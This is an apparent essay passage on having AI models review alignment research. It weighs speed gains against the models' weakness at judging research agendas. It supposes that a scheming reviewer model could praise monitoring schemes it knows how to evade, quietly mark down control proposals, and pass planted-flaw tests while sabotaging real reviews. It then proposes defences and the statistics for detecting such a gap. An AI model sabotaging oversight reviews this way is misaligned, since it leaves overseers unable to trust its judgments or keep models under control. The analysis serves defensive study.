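AI reviewers could shorten a review by doing its slowest routine work. They could check whether a team's code produces the results it claims, repeat old experiments on a new model, and draft the team's quarterly report from its records. If this cut the output lost to each review from half a month's worth to a tenth of a month's, the best interval in the first example would fall from 7 months to about 3, and the total loss from 14% to 6%. The savings would come from gathering evidence faster, so the project would not have to let a model make any decisions.

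Models are less ready to judge whether a line of research is worth pursuing. METR asked models to design evaluations and score philosophical arguments. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful, and the models scored the arguments less well than people did. Choosing between agent foundations and AI control is much more like scoring an argument than debugging a program. These results may not hold for long, but companies train models mainly on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and nobody has such answers for alignment agendas.

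Proposals about controlling models raise a further problem. If the reviewing model were working against its makers, as researchers in AI control assume it might be, it could praise monitoring schemes that it knew how to evade. Scoring good schemes slightly lower would be enough to skew the review, and humans could easily mistake this for ordinary disagreement. Even an honest model could share a blind spot with the models under study, particularly if the same company had trained both.

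A project could limit this danger by using older or weaker models from several developers, and by never showing a model which proposals would constrain its own successors. It could also test its AI reviewers by inserting known flaws into proposals on control and on unrelated subjects, then comparing how many the model found in each. If the model found 90% of the flaws in other work and 60% of those in control work, fifty proposals of each kind would be enough to show that the gap was unlikely to be chance. Reliably detecting a gap between 90% and 80% would take about two hundred of each. A capable model might recognise the planted flaws as a test and report them all, but still mark down real proposals that threatened it.
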